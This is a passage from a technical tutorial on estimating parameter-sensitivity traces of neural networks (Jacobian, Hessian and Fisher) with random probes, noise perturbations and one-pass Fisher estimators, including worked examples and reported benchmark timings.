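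Few predictions of output change need that much accuracy. In the noisy-hardware experiment, the first-order prediction was far too low, and a more precise trace would not have corrected it. Plain Rademacher probes are therefore a sensible default for total sensitivity. Hutch++ and XTrace are worth using when the individual estimates vary widely and the application needs an error of 1% or less, for example when checking a faster approximation against a reference value.

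## Estimating the Jacobian trace of a real network

On a real network, Hutchinson's estimator takes a few lines of code. Because JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same trace, we can either draw a random vector for the outputs and differentiate back to the weights, or draw one for the weights and differentiate forward to the outputs. We can also skip differentiation by adding noise to the weights and measuring how far the outputs move.

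### Three procedures

The *backward procedure* puts the probe on the outputs:

1. Run the network on an input x and keep the intermediate values.
2. Draw a probe u with one random entry per output.
3. Compute Jᵀu with a backward pass. In most software this means differentiating the single number uᵀf(x; w) with respect to the weights.
4. Add up the squared entries of Jᵀu.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new probes and average the results.

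In the running example, u = (1, 1) gives Jᵀu = (3, 0) and a result of 9, while u = (1, −1) gives (−1, 2) and a result of 5. The average is 7, the exact trace. All the probes for one input can share the forward run, but the PyTorch library deletes the intermediate values after the first backward pass unless told to keep them. These values take up memory, and so does Jᵀu, which has one entry per weight.

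The *forward procedure* puts the probe on the weights:

1. Draw a probe v with one random entry per weight.
2. Run the network in forward mode on x, with v as the rates of change of the weights. This gives Jv.
3. Add up the squared entries of Jv.
4. Repeat with new probes and average.

Here v = (1, 1) gives Jv = (2, 1), with squared length 5, and v = (1, −1) gives Jv = (0, 3), with squared length 9. The calculation doesn't need to store intermediate values. The probe has one entry per weight, though a program can generate it one layer at a time from a random seed. The usual obstacle is software. Hazelden notes that some architectures have fast GPU code for only one of the two modes.

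The *noise procedure* uses no derivatives:

1. Run the network on x and save the outputs.
2. Draw a probe v and replace the weights w by w + εv, where ε is a small number.
3. Run the network again, add up the squared changes in the outputs, and divide by ε².
4. Restore the weights from a saved copy, then repeat with new probes and average.

This method works even with software that can only run a model, not train it. Restoring the weights by subtracting εv avoids storing a copy of them, but leaves small rounding errors that build up over many probes. The main difficulty is choosing ε.

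For the language model with a billion weights, a forward pass on a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹² operations and a backward pass about 4 × 10¹². Forward mode turns each matrix multiplication into three, so it takes about 6 × 10¹².

| Procedure | Operations for 10 probes | Extra memory | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 42 × 10¹² | Intermediate values, one gradient | Mixing up inputs in a batch |
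| Forward | 60 × 10¹² | One probe, or a seed | Missing forward-mode code |
| Noise | 22 × 10¹² | Copy of the weights | ε too large or too small |

### Choosing between them

With Gaussian probes, one backward estimate has variance 2‖JJᵀ‖_F² and one forward estimate has variance 2‖JᵀJ‖_F². The two variances are equal because the matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the squared Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. An estimate from a probe over a billion weights is therefore no noisier than one from a probe over ten outputs. In the running example, both variances are 62. The noise procedure has the same variance when ε is small enough.

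Forward and backward Gaussian probes have the same variance, but Rademacher probes can differ because they remove the variance from the diagonal entries, and JJᵀ and JᵀJ have different diagonals. Suppose a classifier has ten outputs, trace T and an effective rank of 5. A Gaussian probe then has variance 0.4T². The ten diagonal entries of JJᵀ add up to T, so their squares add up to at least T²/10, and a backward Rademacher probe has variance of at most 0.2T². The diagonal entries of JᵀJ also add up to T, but there are millions of them, one for each weight. If the weights have similar sensitivities, the squares add up to almost nothing and the variance of a forward Rademacher probe stays close to 0.4T². One backward Rademacher probe gives the exact trace when the network has a single output, but its guaranteed advantage is negligible when there are 100,000 outputs.

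Probes with fewer entries also benefit more from being made perpendicular to one another. If m random perpendicular probes with d entries each have length √d, the variance of their averaged estimate is (d − m)/(d − 1) times that of m independent probes from the sphere. In the running example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so two probes leave no error. But making 100 probes perpendicular reduces the variance by only 3% over 3,200 outputs, and by 0.01% over a million weights.

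Hazelden instead uses some perpendicular probes to compute the exact trace within a random subspace and the rest to estimate the trace outside it. When m is much smaller than d, the subspace contains very little of the trace, so according to the variance formula this method should do slightly worse than plain probes. Hazelden reports that it usually did better in practice. For a large network, plain Rademacher probes are simpler, and orthogonalizing them should help little under either formula.

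### Sensitivities of single weights and layers

Apart from any difference in variance, the backward procedure has the advantage of also estimating each weight's sensitivity, because each square that step 4 adds up is an estimate for one weight. This is the row-norm estimation from the previous section, where the two probes in the example gave (9, 0) and (1, 4), with mean (5, 2).

Adding the squares within each layer gives that layer's sensitivity. If we again count the four outgoing coefficients of the example as weights, the same two probes give:

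| Probe | First layer | Second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9 | 2.02 | 11.02 |
| (1, −1) | 5 | 2.02 | 7.02 |
| Mean | 7 | 2.02 | 9.02 |

The estimate for the second layer has no noise because each of the layer's weights feeds only one output. Each of the layer's entries in Jᵀu is a single derivative with a random sign, and squaring removes the sign. With Rademacher probes, the estimate for a dense final layer has no noise if the layer acts only once per input and doesn't share its weights with another layer. A language model's final layer acts at every token, so its estimate is noisy when the outputs include the logits at every position.

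*Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (2026) makes the same split for a single output number, then divides each group's part by the total to get shares that add up to 1. With random probes, the parts and the total should be averaged over the probes before dividing. In the table, the first layer's true share is 7/9.02, or 78%, but averaging the two probes' separate shares gives 76%.

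The previous section described another diagonal estimator, which multiplies v by JᵀJv entry by entry. It requires both modes of differentiation, and with Gaussian probes it is never more accurate than squaring the entries of Jᵀu. *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* (2012) compares all estimators that factor a symmetric matrix as ABᵀ and multiply the matching entries of Au and Bu. For entry i, the variance is the squared length of row i of A times the squared length of row i of B, plus the square of the true diagonal entry. The inner product of the two rows must equal the true entry, so the product of their lengths is smallest when the rows point the same way, as they do when A = B = Jᵀ. In the example, the variance for w₂ is 8 with squared entries and 9 with the other estimator. The gap grows with the size of the off-diagonal entries in the weight's row of JᵀJ.

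The forward and noise procedures return only a change in the outputs, not which weights caused it. Separating the layers requires one run per layer, with the probe set to zero in all the others, so a 64-layer model takes 64 runs per probe.

*Q-WAM* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) uses backward probes on models that generate a robot's movements over several denoising steps. A single backward pass through all the steps returns Jᵀu for every layer at every step. With 12 Gaussian probes per input, the method needs about 1/37 as many backward passes as the exact computation. Its Jacobians are taken with respect to each layer's inputs instead of its weights, but the procedure is otherwise the same. For weights, *Sophia* (2023), a paper on training language models, reports that two related per-weight estimates each take about as much time and memory as one gradient.

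### How large the noise should be

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TULiP*, prove that the noise procedure gives the right answer in the limit. They use it to detect images unlike a classifier's training data. Suppose the Jacobian changes by less than γ times the distance that the weights move, and the network's outputs and derivatives are bounded. Suppose also that the noise η = εv has mean zero and covariance ε²I, and that the averages of ‖η‖³ and ‖η‖⁴ are at most constant multiples of ε³ and ε⁴. Then, as ε goes to zero,

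E‖f(x; w + η) − f(x; w)‖² / ε² → tr(JJᵀ).

The proof bounds the linearization error of each output by γ‖η‖². The average squared output change can then differ from the average of ‖Jη‖² by at most

2√K γ ‖J‖_F E‖η‖³ + K γ² E‖η‖⁴.

Dividing by ε² leaves one term proportional to ε and one proportional to ε², and both vanish as ε → 0. The proof also covers noise rescaled by a diagonal matrix Γ, and the limit is then tr(JΓ²Jᵀ). This equals tr(JᵀJC) with C = Γ², so the procedure can estimate the effect of noise whose size differs from weight to weight.

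The bound helps little in choosing ε. Gaussian noise has a length of about ε√p, so the constants grow quickly with the number of weights. Zhang and colleagues use ε = 0.005 and ten noisy copies of each network. At that ε, the noise for a network with 25 million weights has a length of about 25. The condition on γ also rules out ReLU, which their main image classifiers use. If no unit's input is exactly zero, the limit still holds for a ReLU network, because small enough noise almost never switches a unit on or off.

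When ε is non-zero, curvature biases the estimate. In the running example with ε = 0.1, adding more probes makes the average settle at the 6.52 found earlier instead of 7.

If ε is too small, rounding causes the error instead. The procedure subtracts two nearly equal outputs and divides by a small number, which magnifies any rounding in either of them. Suppose T is the true trace, c measures the curvature, and R is the average squared rounding error in the output change. For a smooth network, the procedure then gives about

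T + cε² + R/ε²

on average, and the two errors together are smallest when ε⁴ = R/c (if c is positive). Take an output near 1.5 that responds to a weight change z by z + z², so that T = 1 and c = 3. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, R is about 10⁻⁵. With ε = 0.1 the curvature error is 3% and the rounding error 0.1%. With ε = 0.01 they are 0.03% and 10%. The best choice is about 0.04, with a total error of about 1%. In 32-bit arithmetic the rounding error at ε = 0.01 is negligible.

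Rounding can also remove the noise before it reaches the outputs, as in the earlier linearity check. In bfloat16 with ε = 0.0005, almost every draw leaves w₁ = 1 unchanged, although w₂ = 0.1 still moves. The estimate for the running example is then about 2.2 instead of 7, and you can't tell from the output that it is wrong.

A simple test is to repeat the procedure with ε/2 and the same v's. If the two answers agree, both errors are probably small. Halving the difference between the network's outputs at w + εv and w − εv removes the second-order term and gives the exact answer for z + z². This takes two runs per probe instead of one and removes only part of the error from ReLU units that switch.

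*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) studied models that predict how a scene will change after an action. It estimated their sensitivity to noise in the input images in two ways, with finite differences and with Jacobian-vector products. On every task, both estimates were lower for the version of the model trained on noisy images. Two estimates can agree on which model is more sensitive without agreeing on the size of the trace, but the ranking is enough for choosing between models.

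### Batches of inputs

The sensitivity matrix G averages JᵀJ over inputs, and running inputs in batches is much faster than running them singly. For the backward procedure, give each input n in a batch of N its own independent probe uₙ. One backward pass on the sum of all the uₙᵀf(xₙ; w) returns the sum of the Jₙᵀuₙ, whose squared length is

Σₙ ‖Jₙᵀuₙ‖² + Σ_{n≠m} uₙᵀJₙJₘᵀuₘ.

The cross-terms in the second sum average to zero because the probes are independent, so dividing by N gives an unbiased estimate of tr(G). If the code averages over the batch before the backward pass, as training code usually does, the squared length is smaller by a factor of N² and has to be multiplied by N rather than divided by it.

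Using the same u for every input is a more serious mistake, because the cross-terms then don't vanish. After division by N², the result estimates the squared norm of the *average* Jacobian, which measures the sensitivity of the batch's average output. Opposite changes in the outputs for different inputs cancel in that average. In the running example, the input x = −1 switches off both hidden units, so its Jacobian is zero. Over a batch of x = 1 and x = −1, tr(G) is 3.5, but the squared norm of the average Jacobian is 1.75.

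The forward and noise procedures can use one v for the whole batch because they square each input's output change separately. The average over the batch is vᵀGv, whose expectation is tr(G).

Both methods lose some accuracy by combining inputs. With Gaussian probes, a batched backward pass and a shared v both have variance 2‖G‖_F². If every input had the same Jacobian, G would be the same for 100 inputs as for one, so combining them would not reduce the noise. With an effective rank of 5, the typical error from one batched probe would be 63%. Measuring ‖Jₙᵀuₙ‖² separately for the 100 inputs and averaging would reduce it to 6%. The difference is smaller when the inputs have dissimilar Jacobians.

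Measuring each input separately requires a separate gradient for each one. For 100 inputs and a billion weights, storing all the gradients at once would take 400 gigabytes. One can instead process the inputs one at a time, or use a library such as *BackPACK* (2019), which extracts additional quantities during the backward pass. For a dense layer that acts once per input, the product form from the section on activation functions gives each gradient's squared norm without building the gradient.

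Transformers apply each layer at every token, so the product form fails. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) instead estimates each example's gradient norm, which private training needs in order to limit the gradient's length. Its method multiplies the longer side of a layer's gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to k rows, without building the full gradient. For a layer of 8,192 × 2,048 weights and k = 32, this takes about 330,000 inner products instead of 16.8 million, and the method reduced peak memory by 39%. A version based on Hutch++ saved about as much memory but took nearly three times as long. With k = 32, the typical error in one text's squared norm is at most 25% per layer, and averaging over many texts reduces it further.

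### Details that change the answer

Some networks use the same weight in several places. Many language models, for example, use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to score possible output tokens. Automatic differentiation handles such weights correctly, but the noise procedure has to add the same noise everywhere the weight is used. Independent noise in each place is correct only if the hardware stores separate copies that can fail independently.

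The trace also depends on which weights are included. In the running example, giving each hidden unit a bias (a weight added to the unit's input) would raise the trace from 7 to 14. Zhang and colleagues perturb every weight, including the biases and the scale and shift parameters of batch normalization. If a rounding scheme leaves the biases and batch normalization parameters in high precision, the trace should exclude them.

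Low precision affects the backward and forward procedures less than the noise procedure, because they don't subtract nearly equal outputs. They can still lose accuracy when squaring and adding. In float16, the older 16-bit format, the square of a gradient entry of 0.0001 becomes zero because it is smaller than any positive number the format can represent. In bfloat16, a running total of ones stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds down to 256. The passes can usually run in 16 bits if the squares and sums use 32.

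Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, should be disabled. With dropout on, the backward and forward procedures measure the average sensitivity of randomly thinned networks, which is still a meaningful quantity. The noise procedure, however, fails if its two runs drop different units. If that difference alone produces a squared output change of 0.01, it adds 10,000 to the estimate when ε = 0.001.

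Batch normalization should use its stored mean and variance. In training mode, it computes them from each batch instead, so the outputs for one input depend on the other inputs in the batch, and the derivatives are those of a different function from the one used at inference. In most libraries, each forward pass in training mode also updates the stored values, which changes the model being measured.

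### Error bars

Two things make an estimate of tr(G) uncertain: the random probes and the choice of inputs. *RB-LDC* (2026), a paper on noise in the internal codes of image generators, proves that the backward estimate of the whole matrix is unbiased when each of N inputs has its own q independent Gaussian probes, at a cost of Nq backward passes. If A is the variance of the trace between inputs and B is the variance from a single probe, then the average has variance

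A/N + B/(Nq).

For a fixed number of backward passes, the second term is constant, so the variance is lowest with one probe per input and as many inputs as possible. If we also count the forward pass, which takes half as many operations as the backward pass, the best q is about √(B/(2A)). Three probes per input are therefore best only when the probes add about 18 times as much variance as the inputs do.

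When each input has its own separate backward estimates, the error bar is the standard deviation of the N per-input probe averages, divided by √N. This includes the uncertainty from both the random probes and the choice of inputs, provided that the inputs are independent, so ten passages from one book should count as a single input.

The same formula is wrong for the forward and noise procedures if all the inputs share the same v, because one unusual v can raise every result at once. In that case, the spread should be calculated across different v's, and it measures only the probe error for that set of inputs. *RB-LDC* recommends comparing estimates from separate groups of probes, which works for any of the procedures.

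The backward products also give the effective rank, which we can use to predict how many more probes we need. Hazelden shows that for two independent probes u and u′, the squared inner product of Jᵀu and Jᵀu′ averages ‖JJᵀ‖_F². In the running example, its possible values are 81, 25, 9 and 9, with mean 31. The trace is 7, so the effective rank is 7²/31, or about 1.6.

These error bars don't include the bias from ε or the error of the first-order model. With enough probes, the noise procedure in the running example would give 6.52 with a tiny error bar.

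### Timings on two small networks

Hazelden timed the methods against exact traces of the NTK on an ordinary desktop processor, repeating each estimate 50 times. The first network had 15 layers of 64 units and received 50 random inputs. The second, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sequence one step at a time, had 64 hidden units and received 50 random sequences of 15 steps. For the GRU, the trace covered the hidden units at every step instead of only the final outputs.

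| | 15-layer network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 64,704 | 14,592 |
| Numbers tracked | 3,200 | 48,000 |
| Time for the exact trace | 1.96 s | 1,558 s |
| Best for rough estimates | Backward | Forward |
| Time for 1% error | About 0.02 s | Under 0.1 s |
| Best for accurate estimates | Hutch++ | Hutch++ |
| Time for an accurate estimate | 0.06 s (error below 10⁻⁶) | About 10 s (error of 10⁻⁴) |

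Hazelden explains the rough estimates by saying that the better procedure draws its probes from the smaller space. In the first network, backward probes have 3,200 entries and forward probes have 64,704. In the GRU, the forward probes are shorter. Gaussian probes give the same variance in either direction, so length alone can't make an estimate noisier. But longer probes take more time to draw and orthogonalize, and the timings include that work. Rademacher probes can also give lower variance in the smaller space, as in the ten-class example.

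Hutch++ did best at high accuracy because a few directions accounted for most of the trace, and it computes their share exactly. In the 15-layer network, it used about 600 products with JJᵀ, compared with 3,200 for the exact trace. It ran 33 times faster with about a fifth as many products, so each product must have taken longer in the larger batches. Memory traffic is a likely reason.

The GRU's speedup of more than 10,000-fold at 1% error is partly due to a slow baseline. The exact calculation used 48,000 products with JJᵀ, each requiring a backward and a forward pass. One forward-mode pass per weight would have given the same trace in 14,592 passes, about a seventh of the work. The random probes would still have been more than 1,000 times faster than this method.

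In a third test, on a trained classifier of handwritten digits, Hutch++ estimated the effective rank of the NTK to within 1% in about a hundredth of the time the exact calculation took. All these networks are small. A billion-weight language model has about 15,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the first two tests, and its exact trace is not available for comparison.

### Language models

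A model with 100,000 possible tokens has 100 million outputs on a 1,000-token text, counting the logits at every position. Computing the exact trace would take one backward pass per output, so some form of sampling is unavoidable.

Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, tracked the trace while training language models of several sizes with the Llama 2 architecture on short stories. Together with two other quantities, the measurements less than doubled the total computation and memory. They write the squared length of the loss gradient as a product of three factors:

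squared gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs × tr(JJᵀ) × spectral position.

Spectral position lies between 0 and 1, and is high when the loss gradient points along the output directions that respond most strongly to the weights. In the running example, it is 0.64 for a loss gradient of (1, 1) over the outputs (9 ≈ 2 × 7 × 0.64) and 0.36 for a loss gradient of (1, −1) (5 ≈ 2 × 7 × 0.36).

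This is why the gradient norms that training software already records can't replace random probes. They measure sensitivity only in the output direction set by the current errors. Nikolaou and colleagues found that spectral position fell during training and reached lower values in larger models. Inferring the trace from the loss gradient would therefore underestimate it by more as training went on, and by the most in the largest models.

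*The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) extends the earlier work to all of a network's internal values at once and provides a software library that estimates traces without building the matrix. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues checked their formulas on Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million weights. Those checks concern how the matrix factorizes, so they don't show how many probes a language model needs.

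For logits, the plain trace also counts changes that don't affect the model's predictions, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average logit before measuring sensitivity. The paper studies changes to a language model's hidden states, but the same correction works for weights. In the backward procedure, this means subtracting the average of u's entries from each entry. The probe (1, 1) then becomes (0, 0) and gives 0, while (1, −1) is unchanged and gives 5. The corrected trace is the average of these, 2.5. If the two outputs of the running example were logits, almost two thirds of the original trace of 7 would therefore come from changes that don't affect the probabilities.

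## From output change to loss change: Hessian and Fisher traces

Some output changes have little or no effect on a classifier's predicted probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged, and raising the largest logit hardly changes them when the model is already certain. A loss function weights each output change by how much it affects the prediction, so many methods for rounding, pruning and training estimate a trace built from the loss instead of tr(G).

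They start from the second-order expansion of the loss L around the trained weights,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian. If δ is random with mean zero, the gradient term averages to zero even when training stopped short of a minimum, and the expected increase in the loss is ½ tr(HC). For a known change, such as pruning a particular weight, the gradient term drops out only if g is close to zero.

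### Splitting the Hessian in two

The chain rule splits the Hessian for one input into

H = JᵀMJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂yₖ) ∇²fₖ,

and averaging over inputs gives the Hessian of the whole loss. M is the K × K matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Jacobian part, JᵀMJ, is known as the Gauss–Newton matrix. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, point out that it is exactly the Hessian we would get by replacing the network with its first-order model. The residual part contains the network's own second derivatives, each multiplied by the slope of the loss in that output.

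For the squared error ½‖y − t‖², where t is the list of correct outputs, M is the identity and the Jacobian part averages to G, so the output trace and the Hessian trace differ only because of the residual part. Arpit drops the residual part to write output sensitivity in terms of the Hessian. With this approximation, the earlier prediction for rounding becomes (s²/12) tr(H). For the jitter that stochastic gradient descent leaves in a network with one output, the prediction is ησ²/(2b) × tr(H), where η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the model's errors. The expected increase in this loss is half the squared output change.

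The product y = w₁w₂ from earlier, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1, shows how the residual part changes the Hessian. The Jacobian part, JᵀMJ, has rows (0.01, 0.2) and (0.2, 4). If the correct answer is 0.2, the error is zero and this is the whole Hessian. If the correct answer is 1.2, the error is −1 and the Hessian has rows (0.01, −0.8) and (−0.8, 4). One of its eigenvalues is then negative, which is impossible for JᵀMJ with any of the usual losses.

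The survey *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows that if no output's matrix of second derivatives stretches any vector by more than a factor of L_r, then H and JᵀJ differ by at most L_r times the sum of the absolute errors. For the product, this bound is 1 × 1 = 1, which equals the actual difference.

The trace is 4.01 for both answers because the residual part has only zeros on its diagonal. This diagonal is also zero for any ReLU network made of separate dense layers. With a fixed set of units switched on, the outputs are linear in the weights of any one layer, so their second derivatives can be nonzero only for pairs of weights in different layers. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) proves this for a network with one hidden layer, where each layer's block of the Hessian equals its block of the Gauss–Newton matrix. For such networks, the Hessian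 and Gauss–Newton traces are equal even if the model fits its data badly.

However, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) warn in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* that products and normalization layers, both of which transformers have, can produce residual terms even when all of a network's activation functions are ReLU.

GELU puts residual terms directly on the Hessian's diagonal. For example, suppose the network's output comes from a single GELU unit with input weight 0.1. The Jacobian part of the diagonal entry for that weight is 0.34, and the output's second derivative with respect to the weight is 0.79. If the output is 0.1 too high, the residual part adds 0.08 to the entry. If the output is 1 too low, the residual part subtracts 0.79, which makes the total −0.45.

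According to *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024), earlier work found that the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits such terms, closely tracks the full Hessian during training. But Dauphin and colleagues found a case where the difference matters. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, with an added penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which brings a product with the Hessian into each training step. Without the penalty, the ReLU and GELU versions both reached 76.8% accuracy on the ImageNet photo dataset. As the penalty's strength increased up to 0.1, the GELU version improved and the ReLU version got worse. When they gave ReLU an artificial second derivative and removed GELU's, the penalty's effectiveness changed.

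The two findings are compatible. Two matrices can have nearly the same large eigenvalues and still give different results when multiplied by a particular vector. Their traces can also differ, because a tiny difference in each diagonal entry adds up over millions of weights.

### Softmax classifiers and the Fisher information matrix

The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, −log p(label), where p is the list of softmax probabilities. Its slope with respect to the logits is p − e, where e has a 1 at the label and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives

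M = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The label has dropped out, so we can compute JᵀMJ from inputs alone.

The Fisher information matrix F measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as the weights move. To define it, draw a label from the model's own probabilities, take the gradient of that label's log-probability, and average the gradient times its transpose over labels and inputs. By the chain rule, the gradient is Jᵀ(e − p). When the model draws the labels, (e − p)(e − p)ᵀ has average entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere, which is M again. Hence

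F = average of JᵀMJ over inputs.

For softmax classifiers, the Fisher information matrix F and the Gauss–Newton matrix are the same. The quantity ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Treat the two outputs of the running example as logits, and let p be the probability of class 2. Only the gap y₂ − y₁ affects p, and its gradient is (1, −2), with squared length 5. M has p(1 − p) in its diagonal entries and −p(1 − p) in the others, so tr(F) = 5p(1 − p). Adding a fixed constant to one logit changes the confidence without changing J:

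| Logit gap | p | Output trace | Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 (the original example) | 0.69 | 7 | 1.07 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 7 | 0.0495 |

At p = 0.99, the outputs respond to the weights as strongly as at p = 0.5, but the Fisher trace is 25 times smaller. Higher confidence can even shrink the Fisher trace while output sensitivity grows. Multiplying all the outgoing coefficients of the original example by 10 raises the output trace from 7 to 700, while the Fisher trace falls from 1.07 to 0.17.

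A small Fisher value is informative only about small weight changes, because M changes with the logits. Suppose a large weight change lowers the gap from 4.6 to −0.4, so that p falls from 0.99 to 0.4 and the decision flips. The Fisher approximation gives a divergence of 0.12, but the true value is 0.86. The output trace doesn't have this particular problem, because it doesn't depend on the softmax.

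With a softmax, the residual part needn't become small *relative* to the Jacobian part as a model fits its data, which complicates the usual claim that the residual part vanishes. At p = 0.99 with the correct label, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −0.01 and the factor in the Jacobian part is 0.0099, and both shrink as confidence rises. The residual part can still cancel across inputs. If the model is right on 99 of 100 similar inputs, the slopes add up to 99 × (−0.01) + 0.99 = 0. If it has memorized the training set and is right on all 100, the slopes are all negative and don't cancel.

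### The empirical Fisher

Many programs use the dataset's labels instead of labels drawn from the model, and average the squared gradients of the ordinary training loss. The result is called the "empirical Fisher". It is popular because training already computes those gradients, but it generally differs from the true Fisher matrix.

In the running example, the true and empirical Fisher both have a trace of 1.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99, the true trace is 0.0495, but the empirical trace is 0.0005 if the label is class 2 and 4.90 if it is class 1, so it is off by a factor of 99 either way. Averaging the two empirical values with the model's probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, gives exactly 0.0495. The empirical Fisher is accurate on average if labels occur as often as the model predicts. It is far too small on memorized training data and far too large on data with many confident mistakes.

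### Hessian-vector products

We can multiply the Hessian H by a vector v without storing H. We compute the gradient g while keeping the computation graph, form the scalar gᵀv, and differentiate it with respect to the weights. Because v is constant, the result is Hv. Hutchinson's estimator then averages vᵀHv over random probes v.

For the product with error −1, the gradient is (−0.1, −2). The probe v = (1, 1) gives Hv = (−0.79, 3.2) and a trace estimate vᵀHv of 2.41. The probe v = (1, −1) gives Hv = (0.81, −4.8) and an estimate of 5.61. The two estimates average to 4.01, which is the trace.

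Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*, estimate every layer's Hessian trace from one Hessian-vector product. They draw a single random probe v over all the weights, compute v ⊙ Hv to estimate the Hessian's diagonal, and sum the entries within each layer. The product takes about as long as two backward passes, regardless of the number of layers.

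If w₁ and w₂ in the product were separate layers, the two probes would estimate the layers' traces as (−0.79, 3.2) and (0.81, 4.8), which average to the correct (0.01, 4). But either probe alone misses the first layer's trace of 0.01 by 0.8, entirely because of the term linking the layers. The paper applies the usual variance formula for Rademacher probes to each layer's block. That formula is for probes restricted to one layer, and it gives a variance of zero here. With m probes over the whole network, each layer's variance also includes the squared norms of the blocks that link it to other layers, divided by m. A layer with a small trace and strong links to other layers may therefore need its own probes.

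The paper recommends 5 to 10 probes per batch. On two image classifiers with batches of 128 images, additional probes helped little because the choice of batch had become the main source of variation.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and a recurrent layer applies them at many time steps. If a program treats each use as a separate copy of the weights and adds up the copies' traces, it leaves out the second derivatives between copies, which can bias the result in either direction. Automatic differentiation avoids this by default because it adds the gradients from all the uses before differentiating the second time. Adding up squared derivatives position by position in a transformer is the same mistake as adding up the copies' traces.

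Weight decay can also distort the result. The experiments used a penalty of 0.0005 times the squared length of the weights, which adds 0.001 to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, this adds about 11,000 to the trace. An estimate of sensitivity should leave this term out because the penalty doesn't depend on the network's outputs.

A Hessian trace can be close to zero because large positive and negative eigenvalues cancel, and then it is a poor measure of sensitivity. Averaging ‖Hv‖² over the same probes estimates the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues and so has no negative terms to cancel the positive ones.

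Bolshim and Kugaevskikh used the layer traces to detect when a network was memorizing wrong labels. Their rule flagged 179 of 180 training runs with wrong labels and 16 of 120 clean runs. The traces are therefore useful for detecting memorization, but the experiment didn't test whether they predict the damage from changing weights.

### A Fisher estimate from one backward pass

For classifiers, Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, estimates the Fisher information matrix without any second derivatives:

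1. Run the network on a batch and compute log p(y|x) for every input x and every class y.
2. Draw a random sign, +1 or −1, for each pair of input and class.
3. Multiply each log-probability by its sign and by √p(y|x), then add everything up to get a single number h. Treat the square roots as constants, so that the software doesn't differentiate them.
4. Compute the gradient of h with one backward pass.
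5. Square each entry of the gradient to estimate the diagonal of F. The sum of the squares estimates the trace.

As in the batched backward procedure, the cross-terms average to zero. Each remaining term is p(y|x) times a squared derivative of log p(y|x), and these terms add up to the diagonal of F. Sun's version sums over inputs, so we divide by the number of inputs to get the average used here.

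In the running example at p = 0.5, the trace estimate is 0 when the signs are equal and 2.5 when they are opposite, with a mean of 1.25. At p = 0.99, the estimates are 0.040 and 0.059, with a mean of 0.0495. The error of a single estimate falls from 100% to 20%, so unlike the empirical Fisher, this method doesn't fail on confident predictions.

Sun proves that the estimate is correct on average, and gives its variance for each diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ. With Gaussian numbers in place of the signs, the variance is 2Fᵢᵢ². With random signs it is

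2Fᵢᵢ² − 2 Σₓ Σ_y p(y|x)² (∂ log p(y|x)/∂wᵢ)⁴.

The standard deviation is therefore at most √2 times the true value. If J batches contribute equally and each uses its own signs, the relative error falls to at most √(2/J).

Sun tested the method on DistilBERT, a small language model, using 128 batches of 64 texts. One version was fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews (the SST-2 dataset). The other had an untrained final layer for sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBpedia). The exact diagonal took one backward pass per text and class, or about 115,000 for DBpedia, while the estimates took 128. The table gives the average relative error over all weights:

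| Method | SST-2 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 115% | 59% |
| Random signs, full M | 18% | 22% |
| Random signs, M replaced by diag(p) | 34,100% | 25% |
| Random signs, largest eigenvalue of M only | 5% | 80% |

In the running example at p = 0.99, replacing M by diag(p) gives a trace of 4.97, about a hundred times the true value, because diag(p) doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident.

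Keeping only the largest eigenvalue of M worked best on SST-2. SST-2 has two classes, so M has only one non-zero eigenvalue and nothing is lost. Each input then needs one random sign instead of two, and the estimate has almost no noise if a single uncertain review accounts for most of a batch's Fisher information. With 14 classes and an untrained final layer, M has many eigenvalues of similar size, so keeping only one loses most of the matrix.

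The averages slightly overstate the accuracy of the estimates. In the SST-2 test, 72% of the word-embedding weights had a Fisher value of zero, mostly because they belong to words that never appeared in the sample. The estimate is also zero for these weights, which make up about a quarter of the model. Leaving them out raises the error of the full random-sign method from 18% to about 24%. The method is still far more accurate than the empirical Fisher and ran at about the same speed, so there is little reason to prefer the empirical version for measuring sensitivity.

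### The noise depends on the layer

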